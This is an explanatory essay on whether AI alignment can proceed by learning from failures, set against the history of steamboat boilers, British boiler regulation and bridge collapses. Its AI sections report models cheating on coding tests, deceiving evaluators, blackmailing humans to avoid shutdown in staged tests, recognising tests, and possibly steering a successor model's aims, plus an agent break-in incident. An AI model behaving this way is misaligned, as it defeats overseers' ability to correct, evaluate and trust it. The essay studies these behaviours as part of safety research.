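# Can AI be made safe by learning from its failures, as aircraft, bridges, cars and software were?

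## Who says AI can be made safe the way aircraft were, and what is the argument?

AI alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment in advance, and some researchers and companies doubt that a guarantee is necessary. Engineers could not guarantee the safety of the first boilers, airliners or cars either. They built them, watched some fail, worked out why and changed the next ones. These researchers expect AI to become safe in much the same way.

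*Learning from failure*, or *iteration*, means repeatedly using something, working out why it failed, and changing it. In one round of this process, someone screws a bookshelf to a plasterboard wall, and the shelf falls because plasterboard is too soft to hold the screws. They work this out and put up the next shelf with anchors that grip behind the board.

The *failure rate* helps show whether the cycle is working. It is the number of failures divided by the *exposure*, which is the amount of use over which one counts them, measured in flights, miles, hours or, here, shelf-years. The rate can fall while the number of failures rises. If 2 shelves fall in 200 shelf-years, the rate is 1 per 100. If a landlord then puts up many more shelves and 6 fall in 2,000 shelf-years, the number of accidents has tripled, but the rate has dropped to 0.3 per 100.

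A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a shelf that its owner catches as it starts to sag. The owner can learn as much from it as from a fall, without the damage. A *survivable failure* is one after which society, and the people who must fix the design, can carry on and correct it. An airliner crash that kills everyone on board is survivable in this sense, because investigators can still examine the wreck and the manufacturer can still change the aircraft. *Design stability* is the degree to which the next version resembles the one that failed, so that the lesson still applies. The owner's lesson about plasterboard applies to the next plasterboard wall but is of little use on brick.

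### The argument

Proponents seldom set their argument out in full. Put together from what several of them have written, it runs:

1. Theory alone cannot foresee how a complex system will fail.
2. Use reveals the failures.
3. Developers can explain and fix each failure before the stakes rise much.
4. Other dangerous technologies, aircraft and cars among them, became safe this way.
5. So AI can become safe this way too.

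The history of AI supports the first premise well. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner observed that nearly all progress in deep learning, the training of the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI, had come from experiment and intuition and hardly any from sophisticated theory, and expected alignment to come the same way. The second premise is also plausible, at least for failures that people can see.

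The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which assumes that people notice a failure, that they find its cause quickly, that the fix also works on the next model, and that no irreversible harm happens in the meantime. These are all claims about AI, and aircraft can support them only by analogy. If engineers fixed problems in jets fast enough to keep the danger under control, perhaps they can do the same with AI. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the catastrophic cases are the ones in which this cycle of failure and repair stops working.

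### LeCun, OpenAI and Leike

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has compared AI with aircraft for years. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told a press event in Paris that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nobody had invented the turbojet in 1930, he said, and it later became extremely reliable. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun* that September, he credited the safety of airliners to "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". The magazine's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun has also compared AI with cars. He has granted that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and planes have, but denied that it could wipe out humanity.

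LeCun's version of the argument relies on design and testing before use as well as repair afterwards. In the TIME interview he called it stupid to imagine building the first transatlantic jet and filling it with a thousand people without testing it first. He also wanted guardrails built into an AI system's objectives, so that it could not produce an output that broke them.

Those statements date from the year after ChatGPT appeared, but LeCun has kept to the position. In October 2026 he told a meeting in Seoul that AI development under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that AI advances too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. Days earlier Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, had asked him about that year's incidents with AI agents, including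 the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold an AI system during tests. He was applying the third premise to a real case by treating the incidents as ordinary faults with a known cause and a known repair.

OpenAI makes a more qualified version of the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. It contrasts two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, might arrive. If AGI arrives in one jump, developers can only practise for that moment and treat today's systems with outsized caution. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2. If AGI is instead one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, developers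 make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now believes AGI will arrive in this second way, and concludes that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It calls the resulting policy iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, studying how people use and misuse it, and improving the safeguards.

OpenAI limits the claim in the same document. It says insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, so lessons may not fully carry over when the design changes. It also counts irrecoverable loss among the possible harms, and says it may confine a model to controlled settings or trusted users if the risks outgrow the benefits. Besides learning from use, OpenAI borrows from aerospace and nuclear power the idea of layered defences, which must all fail before an accident happens.

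Critics soon challenged OpenAI's argument. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them small, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed the history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so in Brundage's view the caution of 2019 was already iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden jump in capability. Brundage feared that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that a company would keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. This objection would stand even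 if OpenAI were right about aviation's history, because it concerns who must prove what before a release.

Jan Leike gives the most detailed evidence that developers can fix AI's failures as they appear. He co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI and now works on alignment at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike recalls growing nervous in early 2025 as developers relied more and more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The resulting models cheated on programming tests and deceived people in evaluations, and in staged scenarios most of them would blackmail humans to avoid being shut down.

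Anthropic measured the problem by having one AI model try to draw bad behaviour out of another, for instance by confronting it with an imminent shutdown, while a third model judged the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. The remedy for blackmail and similar behaviour was simple, consisting of some example answers, practice scenarios and synthetic data for the reward system. Leike reports that the rate of such behaviour has been essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

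The models might have seemed to improve only because they had learned to recognise tests. Leike's team examined the models' internals to estimate how much this recognition contributed, and found and removed training data that had encouraged it in Opus 4.5. The finished model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, so Leike judges that recognition had a real effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. He still calls the audit "very imperfect".

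Leike concludes from this record that the path to an AI system able to do alignment research itself looks continuous, and that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as their models change. He does not extend this conclusion to superintelligence. He writes that alignment so far has been "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. When they no longer can, developers will be trying to raise a score on a test they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. Leike calls that problem unsolved and adds that automated AI research may leave little time to solve it.

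### Olah's scale of difficulty

How much repairs like Anthropic's will achieve depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely used diagram that marks five possible levels of difficulty, from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". Apollo was the American programme to land people on the Moon. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

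Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at Anthropic, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) to judge what the successes so far have established. If alignment only requires developers to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, the problem is trivial or at the steam-engine level, and Hubinger expects them to manage it. But he sees little evidence against the Apollo level. When a person can read a transcript and tell whether the model behaved badly, developers can check their work against a correct answer and iterate. With a system smarter than its overseers, they no longer have that answer, so the cycle loses the step in which somebody notices the failure. Hubinger and Leike agree that the hard part is overseeing systems smarter than people and that nobody has faced it yet, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also reports.

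In the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a reader argued to Hubinger that alignment is easier than people feared because developers can fail many times and still be all right: "If a bridge falls, we incorporate learnings into the next one." The reader added that no single new model would gain enough of an advantage to take over, since models are expensive to build and progress has been smooth. Hubinger accepted that last point but saw the danger elsewhere. Developers will use each model to help design its successor, which they can't do with a bridge, and a misaligned model could quietly shape the successor to its own aims.

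"Steam engine" on Olah's diagram could mean the work of inventing the engine or the work of making it safe. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) takes the second reading and estimates the labour in person-years. Making steam engines reasonably safe took an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, while Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it took about 3.5 million. Work on AI safety so far comes to between 3,600 and 27,000. The essay places alignment above steam-engine safety and probably below Apollo, with perhaps 10 to 20% of the work done. Chatbots produced most of these estimates, and the ranges are so wide that they support little beyond a comparison of orders of magnitude. Mathematicians had put only some 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, fewer than engineers put into making steam engines safe, so the upper part of the scale must measure the need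 for new ideas more than the amount of work.

The scale also leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. One participant in the discussion of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* takes the steam-engine level to mean that developers can test their methods beforehand and trust them to carry over, so that no single attempt has to succeed the first time. On that reading, placing alignment at this level already assumes that failures are survivable. The essay does not assume this, and points out that a fairly easy problem can still be fatal if the first serious error allows no second attempt.

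### Aviation as a warning about time

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, uses the aviation record for nearly the opposite purpose in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), to argue against the belief that AI safety will take care of itself because customers will pay for it as the stakes rise. That belief should be most likely to hold in commercial flying, where lives depend on safety and everybody wants it. Flying did become very safe, with about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometre to fall about a hundredfold.

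That is a halving every seven and a half years. At the same pace, safety would improve about two and a half times in a decade. Barak, who expected AI to reach roughly human-level technical ability within two to four years of writing, compares its progress to going from bicycles to spaceships in ten years. He argues that markets and institutions adjust too slowly to keep up with that unaided. He adds that AI safety is harder to measure, because a flight either lands safely or does not, whereas a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Barak still wants developers to learn from deployed systems, and partly for that reason puts detecting misuse ahead of preventing it, but he rejects the idea that this learning will happen fast enough on its own.

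David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, draws on how aviation operates now, whereas LeCun draws on how it became safe. On leaving the company in October 2026, Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of the inevitable failures are growing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He wants AI laboratories to work as airlines and nuclear plants do, with careful planning and redundant safeguards that stop a human error from becoming a disaster, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

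### What a precedent would have to show

People who cite aircraft in this debate can mean that we can learn from failures, that learning from them is enough to make a technology safe, or that the harm done while learning is acceptable. Both sides accept the first claim. Hubinger and Barak doubt the second, at least for the AI systems they expect. TIME's editors were referring to the third when they mentioned the dead passengers.

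To show that people can make a technology safer by learning from its failures, a precedent needs evidence that investigators explained a particular failure, that someone changed a design or rule because of it, and that failures of that kind then became rarer for the same amount of use. A falling death toll alone isn't enough, because people may have used the technology less.

Showing that learning from failure is enough takes much more evidence. The overall failure rate must have fallen to a level that people accept, and lessons from failures in service must have caused most of that fall. If the improvement came mainly from theory, testing before use, generous safety margins or a government that forced reluctant owners to act, then the history supports doing those things for AI as well, and gives little support to releasing AI systems and fixing them after they fail. A field that needed fifty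 years and a fairly stable design to become safe is also weak evidence about AI, where developers replace their models every few months.

Anyone citing the precedent must count the people harmed while the engineers were learning, and consider whether they had any say in the risk. Passengers choose to board an aircraft, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Anyone citing the precedent must also show that people could still correct the design after even the worst failure. Evidence of this for boilers or jets does not settle the question for AI, because whether the worst failure of an AI system would be survivable depends on what such systems can do, and no accident record from another industry contains that information.

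## How did steam boilers stop exploding?

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam, usually to drive an engine. During the nineteenth century, boiler explosions killed thousands of people in factories, on railways and on riverboats. Today boilers rarely explode. The best evidence of how explosions began to decline comes from boats on the Mississippi and its tributaries, because historians have estimated how often their boilers exploded and how far people travelled on the boats.

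### How a boiler bursts

The standard riverboat boiler was an iron cylinder about 32 feet long and three and a half feet across. Hot gas from the fire passed through two wide tubes inside it, called flues, and heated the water around them. The water also kept the iron flues close to its own temperature. If the level dropped below the top of a flue, the bare iron grew red hot and weakened until the steam crushed the flue or tore the boiler open. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*, puts the normal depth of water above the flues at about one inch on these boats, compared with 14 inches in a locomotive.

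The pump that refilled a steamboat's boilers ran off the engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire going at landings because raising steam again took time, and the water boiled away while passengers boarded. Most explosions therefore happened at or near a dock, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). A crowd on one side of the deck added to the danger by tilting the boat, which drained water from the boilers on the higher side.

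A boiler with plenty of water could burst too. Rust and wear thinned the plates until they gave way at ordinary working pressure. The pressure could also climb too high if something blocked the safety valve, a weighted lid that lifts to let steam out.

In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), the British engineer Edward Marten collected records of 1,046 explosions and could suggest a cause for 649 of them. He blamed worn or corroded boilers for 145, wedged valves and similar carelessness for 137, faulty construction or neglected repairs for 125, collapsed tubes for 119, and overheated plates, from low water or other faults, for 114. Marten thought many of these attributions were wrong, but even a rough tally shows that no single repair could have solved the problem.

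Most of the damage in a boiler explosion came after the first crack. Water under pressure can stay liquid far above its usual boiling point. When a crack released the pressure, some of the water turned to steam at once and blew the boiler apart. Bernhardt estimated that a large riverboat boiler held as much energy as 300 pounds of dynamite.

### Why engines moved to high pressure

Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, recounts the history of high-pressure steam engines in an essay warning programmers against repeating it (IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). James Watt's engines, the best of the late eighteenth century, used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt knew that higher pressure would give more power for less money, but he opposed it because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans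 in the United States soon built high-pressure engines without the bulky condenser that Watt's engines used to turn steam back into water.

The new engine suited the American West. It was light enough for boats that had to float in shallow water and strong enough to push them against fast currents. It wasted fuel, but wood was plentiful there, while money and skilled mechanics were scarce. Boiler pressures on the riverboats started at 50 to 125 pounds per square inch and passed 200 by the mid-1850s.

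### Valves, plugs and the people who defeated them

To prevent explosions, engineers added safety valves and fusible plugs, which are pieces of soft alloy that should melt and release steam when the boiler's metal overheats. Explosions kept increasing. Leveson says this was because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and had designed the devices for careful operators, who were rare. Understanding the boiler mattered because a safety valve responds only to pressure, so it can't protect a plate so rusty, or a flue so hot, that it fails at a pressure the valve allows.

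According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, British boiler operators put bricks on safety valves to get more steam, and a factory inspector found a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. On American rivers, a steamboat engineer might have had only three months' training. When another boat overtook his, one captain jumped on the safety valve and swore to beat it or blow up.

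River engineers tied down safety valves partly out of recklessness, but also because they needed the power. A boat that lacked power in a strong current could hit rocks or another boat, and far more passengers had drowned that way than had died in explosions, Bernhardt writes. An engineer who tied down a valve was sometimes accepting a higher risk of explosion to avoid a collision, and a device that took that choice away was bound to meet resistance.

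### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler burst on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The US Treasury then agreed to pay about $1,500 for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. This was the first federal money for private research, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

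Alexander Dallas Bache, a physicist, led the work. His team built a small glass boiler with brass ends, 14 inches long, so they could see the water and compare its true level with the gauge reading. A second boiler, made of iron, was three feet long and sat in a brick furnace. They also took boilers to an abandoned quarry and burst them on purpose. A separate group under the chemist Walter Johnson built a machine to measure how iron and copper lose strength when hot.

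The experiments disposed of several popular theories:

- Many people believed that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the gas then exploded. The team found that it did not.
- Rivermen thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The team raised the pressure slowly in the quarry, and the boiler burst just as violently.
- Engineers feared that water injected into a boiler full of overheated steam would flash into more steam and raise the pressure. The pressure fell, and it fell further the more water the team added.

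The team also found that fusible plugs were unreliable because steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, leaving a mixture with a different melting point. To prevent this, Bache put the alloy inside a closed tube that let heat through but shielded it from the pressure.

The results reached Congress in 1836 and 1837, but few of the people who ran boilers saw them. Only 500 copies of the report on explosions were printed, apart from instalments in the institute's own journal. Langlois and colleagues suggest that popular understanding changed only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the experiments. The old ideas lasted longer in Britain. In 1866 a jury in Leicester blamed exploding gas for a burst boiler. Marten thought the boiler had failed because its manhole weakened the shell.

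The inventor Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, turned Bache's tube into an automatic alarm called the safety guard, and in the 1850s the Treasury put it on hundreds of steamboats. Engineers called it "humbug" and tampered with it, and in 1859 the government prosecuted one of them as an example to the rest. By the early 1860s the device was out of use. Bernhardt thinks it never worked well. The investigators had correctly explained a fault and designed a repair for it, but the repair did little good in practice.

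### Two steamboat acts

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed a steamboat act within months. The act required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no standard to apply. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was the $5 that the owner paid for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

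The much more demanding act of 1852 set up a federal inspection service whose officers could order changes and license engineers and pilots. It also required an adequate supply of water to the boiler, iron plate stamped with its quality, and a safety valve inside a locked case. Every year the inspector had to test each boiler hydrostatically, by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test without exploding.

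The extra half was a *safety margin*, strength beyond the expected load to allow for what the designer does not know. The test could expose a thin plate or a bad seam even if the inspector did not know what had caused it. It also meant that a weak boiler would fail during an inspection, with the fire out, rather than under steam on a crowded boat.

The safety margin in actual use on the river is less certain. Langlois and colleagues give the act's upper limit on working pressure as 110 pounds per square inch, while Bernhardt gives 150 and says that boats usually ran at 175 to 200. A boiler tested for a working pressure of 150 pounds would have withstood 225, which is above that range, but one tested for 110 would have withstood only 165, which is below it.

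### A falling rate and a rising count

Langlois and colleagues measure exposure in person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile). Explosions per million person-miles averaged about 0.044 in 1825–29, 0.009 in 1847–51 and 0.002 in 1856–60.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions per million person-miles | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.080 | 4 | 30 |
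| 1850 | 1,624 | 0.0099 | 16 | 256 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.0022 | 6 | 111 |

Between 1825 and 1850, traffic grew 32-fold while the rate of explosions relative to traffic fell eightfold, so the number of explosions quadrupled. A newspaper reader in 1850 would have seen more and worse disasters than ever before and could reasonably have concluded that boilers were becoming more dangerous. When Congress responded to the disasters and the public anger they caused, the explosion rate had already been falling for a generation.

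### What made the rate fall?

The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that the unregulated industry had failed and that federal law had rescued it. Langlois and colleagues dispute this account. The rate fell about fivefold between the late 1820s and 1847–51, before there was any effective law. They credit the fall mainly to mechanics who kept making small changes. Wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron at the ends of boilers, and clear glass gauges showed the water level. The "doctor", a pump with its own small engine, kept supplying the boiler with water while the boat stood at a landing, which addressed the most notorious cause of explosions.

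These mechanics learned without good theory. Many could not have explained why low water was dangerous, but they had noticed that boilers short of water blew up. By the end of the 1830s nearly every western boat used the same kind of engine and the same long cylindrical boilers, so a lesson from one wreck applied to hundreds of other boats. The industry as a whole also survived every explosion, even the one on the *Moselle*.

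The rate then fell another fivefold in only nine years, between 1847–51 and 1856–60. At its earlier pace it would merely have halved.

Langlois and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the 1852 act from the trend over time. A regression estimates how much of a change goes with each of several factors when the others stay the same. Their factors were the passing of time, the average age of the fleet, how full the boats were, and whether the 1852 act was in force. The coefficients imply that the explosion rate fell by about 16% a year with time alone, though fuller boats partly offset this fall, and that the rate was about 65% lower under the 1852 act than it would otherwise have been. The act of 1838 had no detectable effect.

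They checked the timing by repeating the analysis with false dates for the law. The false dates of 1848 and 1850 showed no significant effect, and those of 1854 and 1856 showed weaker effects than the real date. They also projected the old trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the act. Multiplied by the traffic, that rate gives about 130 explosions in 1853–60, compared with the roughly 47 that happened.

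The regression can't prove that the act caused the whole difference, because it covers only eight years under the new law, and the doctor pump and the glass gauge were spreading just before it passed. Still, the act probably did more than the two fivefold falls suggest, because explosions per person-mile fall when boats carry more people, even if the boilers are no safer. Measured against the tonnage of boats in service, explosions fell by only about half between 1825–29 and 1847–51, and then fourfold by 1856–60. Tonnage understates the improvement, since boats also came to run faster and on more days of the year. But deaths per million person-miles, the closest measure of a traveller's risk, followed a similar pattern. They fell from 0.24 to 0.10 before the act and to 0.03 after it, although a single bad year can change these averages a lot.

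Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their evidence does not support this, because the research hardly reached the rivers before 1849 and the clearest break in the record comes with the act. They think the hydrostatic test was the most important part of the act. If so, much of the later improvement came from finding weak boilers before they failed in service.

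### Britain managed with less law

British factories had the same problem and almost no regulation. Recorded explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and deaths from 209 to 710. Better reporting and the growing number of boilers explain part of the rise. But between about 1840 and 1869, deaths grew faster than the horsepower of Britain's fixed engines, so the failure rate there may well have been rising.

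Many people had no say in the risk they faced from boilers. Boilers stood under pavements and in hotel kitchens, and one that burst at a bobbin factory killed eight children in the school playground next door.

Britain also had a poor system for finding the causes of explosions. Until 1882 the only official inquiry was the coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. The jurors knew nothing about boilers, and coroners often had no money to pay an engineer, so the usual verdict was accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn complained that owners took this as permission to go on as before. One boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt", and injured workers could rarely win damages in court.

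To prevent explosions, Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded a private inspection body in the mid-1850s. It was later known as the Manchester Steam Users' Association, and its engineers inspected members' boilers for a fee. Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* calls it Britain's first boiler inspection authority. Fairbairn said he hoped it would also remove any excuse for government inspection.

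Inspected boilers had a good record, but in 1870 inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. The firms that paid for inspection were probably already careful. An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could not shut it down, and the insurer could only decline to renew the policy. Some owners kept using condemned boilers, occasionally with disastrous results.

The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to investigate them. It did not require boiler inspections or qualified operators. Deaths still fell, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 in 1881–85, while explosions fell only from 48 a year to 38. Much of the improvement came before the act, with deaths already down to 49 in 1878 and 44 in 1879. This comparison omits the yearly figures for the early 1870s because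 Bartrip's table has identical numbers of explosions and deaths for five years running, which looks like a copying error.

The number of boilers kept growing fast, so the failure rate must have fallen further than the number of failures, although nobody can calculate it without a proper census of boilers. Bartrip lists several possible causes. Makers switched from wrought iron to stronger mild steel after 1865, drilled and riveted by machine, and braced the flat ends of boilers better. Private inspection, better medical care, more careful managers and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries may all have helped. The evidence does not show how much each contributed. Boilers in Britain did become safer without compulsory inspection, but only after decades in which deaths rose.

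In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had roughly twice the population. Leveson attributes the British record to high standards, "finally enforced" late in the nineteenth century. Bartrip's history casts doubt on whether the state did much of the enforcing, since bills for compulsory inspection kept failing through the 1880s. Better boilers and insurers who refused bad risks are more likely explanations.

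### The Grover explosion and the first boiler code

The American act of 1852 covered passenger steamboats but not factory boilers. Insurers partly filled the gap. By January 1888 Hartford, the largest of the specialist firms, had carried out 799,582 boiler inspections and found 522,873 defects, according to the engineering handbook *Steam*. The inspections gave owners a chance to repair a boiler before it burst, but only if they had bought a policy and acted on the advice.

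In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It tore up through four storeys of the wooden building, and broken gas pipes fed the fire that followed. The explosion and fire killed 58 people. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, dates the disaster to 10 March and counts 117 injured. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, gives 20 March and 150 injured. The later date is probably right, since Brockton held its centenary service on 20 March 2005.

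The boiler dated from 1890 and was kept in reserve beside newer ones. The chief engineer distrusted it and reportedly used it only reluctantly. The cause of the explosion was already familiar, because engineers had known for decades that old boilers wear out and burst, and Marten had counted 145 cases by 1866. The disaster's main effect was political. After two years of work, Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules with legal power over how people built, repaired and maintained boilers.

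Manufacturers who sold across the country now might have to follow different rules in every state. In 1911, ASME began work on a common *code*, a set of technical rules for design, construction or inspection that usually has the force of law. The first edition, published in 1915, had 114 small pages. By 2001 the code had more than 16,000 larger pages, and all but one US state and every Canadian province had written parts of it into law.

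A code lets builders use lessons from explosions that happened before they were born. It also depends on science developed after those explosions. Leveson calls trial and error a time-tested but very slow way to gather engineering knowledge. She points out that engineers soon start looking for ways to calculate an answer, so they don't have to build each design and wait to see whether it fails.

ASME describes the safety record under the code as outstanding. This is plausible, but ASME cites no accident rates, so readers can't tell from its account how much of the improvement came from the code and how much from better steel or inspection. Adopting the rules took far longer than writing them. South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in May 2005, ninety years after the first code and after 19 earlier bills had failed. While the legislature was considering the successful bill,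 a boiler exploded in Columbia, the state capital, and killed its operator, Tommy Jarvis.

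## What have bridge collapses taught engineers?

Bridge engineers have had far fewer failures to learn from than boiler makers had. Nearly all western steamboats used the same type of boiler, whereas a large bridge is nearly unique because engineers design it for a particular river, soil and set of loads. They may have retired or died before anyone discovers a mistake in the design.

Nobody has a reliable failure rate for bridges either. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes an American database run from New York. The database lists a high number of failures in New York, probably because officials there reported them more diligently than those in other states. It also lists almost twice as many failures in 1993 as in any other year, because the Mississippi and Missouri flooded. The history of bridges can therefore show that engineers explained a collapse and changed their methods,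 but seldom how much safer bridges became as a result.

### The Tay and Quebec bridges

The Tay Bridge carried a railway across a wide estuary at Dundee, Scotland. It was the longest bridge in the world when it opened in 1878, though none of its individual spans was unusually long. The government inspector who approved it hoped to come back and watch a train cross in a high wind, but never did. During a storm in December 1879, the highest spans fell into the river with a train, killing all of the roughly 75 people on board. The engineer and historian Henry Petroski wrote in *American Scientist* (2004) that the designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have faced that night.

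The court of inquiry blamed the diagonal iron ties that stiffened the piers and the fastenings that held them. Poor workmanship had weakened both further. The ties were attached to lugs cast as part of the iron columns, and in tests after the collapse the lugs broke well below their expected strength. More than a century later, researchers who enlarged photographs of the wreck argued that passing trains had already cracked many lugs through metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading.

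Engineers could build better bridges without settling the exact cause of the collapse. British officials set a design wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot for railway bridges, and the builders of the second Tay Bridge and the Forth Bridge near Edinburgh gave them extra strength. Like the pressure test for boilers, this margin gave some protection against causes of failure that nobody had correctly identified.

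The Forth Bridge was a cantilever, in which arms reach out from the piers and hold up a shorter span between their tips. Its success led engineers elsewhere to copy the form. At Quebec, engineers planned a span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's. In August 1907 the half-built bridge collapsed into the St Lawrence with 86 workers on it, and 11 survived.

The designers had lengthened the span from 1,600 feet without properly revising their estimate of the *dead load*, the weight of the bridge itself. By the time someone noticed, the company had made much of the steel, and the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, accepted the higher stresses. A royal commission judged that this error alone was enough to condemn the bridge. But the first part to fail was a huge compression member near the base of one arm. It consisted of steel ribs tied together by a light lattice, and when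 the lattice failed, the ribs buckled. The commission added that engineers did not yet know enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically.

In the weeks before the collapse, workers had found ribs bending, and the bends were growing. On the day of the collapse, Cooper telegraphed the steel company from New York to stop adding load, but nobody passed the order to the site in time. The government took over the project, and its engineers tested large model columns and designed much heavier members. Even so, 13 more workers died in 1916 when the new centre span fell as crews hoisted it into place. The bridge opened the next year and still has the longest cantilever span in the world. Builders attempted so few comparable spans afterwards that we can't use accident rates to measure how much the lesson improved safety.

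### Tacoma Narrows and the wind tunnel

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of only 42 miles an hour. Its deck was unusually slender. The main span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of New York's George Washington Bridge, and the deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot, according to *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013).

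Resonance, the cause many textbooks give for the collapse, does not fit the timing of the bridge's motion. In resonance, small pushes build up a large motion because they arrive in time with an object's natural swing. The pushes supposedly came from eddies that formed regularly behind the deck. In a 42-mile-an-hour wind, eddies would have formed behind a deck of that depth about once a second, but the bridge was twisting once every five seconds.

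Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan set out the better explanation for physics teachers in 1991. As the deck twisted, its angle to the wind changed, and this changed the wind's force on it in a way that pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. Above a critical wind speed, the deck drew more energy from the steady wind in each cycle than friction in the structure could absorb, so the twisting grew until the deck tore apart. Engineers call this *flutter*. To prevent it, designers must make the deck stiff enough, or give it the right shape, to keep the critical speed above any wind the site will get. Keeping the bridge's natural frequency away from that of the eddies isn't enough.

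Designers in 1940 had no accepted way to calculate that speed for a bridge. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington was already testing a model because the bridge had bounced since it opened, and he had suggested remedies days before the collapse. Afterward, wind-tunnel tests became a normal part of designing long bridges. Engineers mount a scaled slice of the deck on springs that imitate the bridge's stiffness. They raise the wind speed until a small disturbance grows instead of dying away, then change the deck's shape and test again. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, had deep open trusses and slots in the roadway to let air through. No major suspension bridge has collapsed from flutter since. Engineers still learn from failures in the tunnel, but those failures damage only a model.

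### The Silver Bridge

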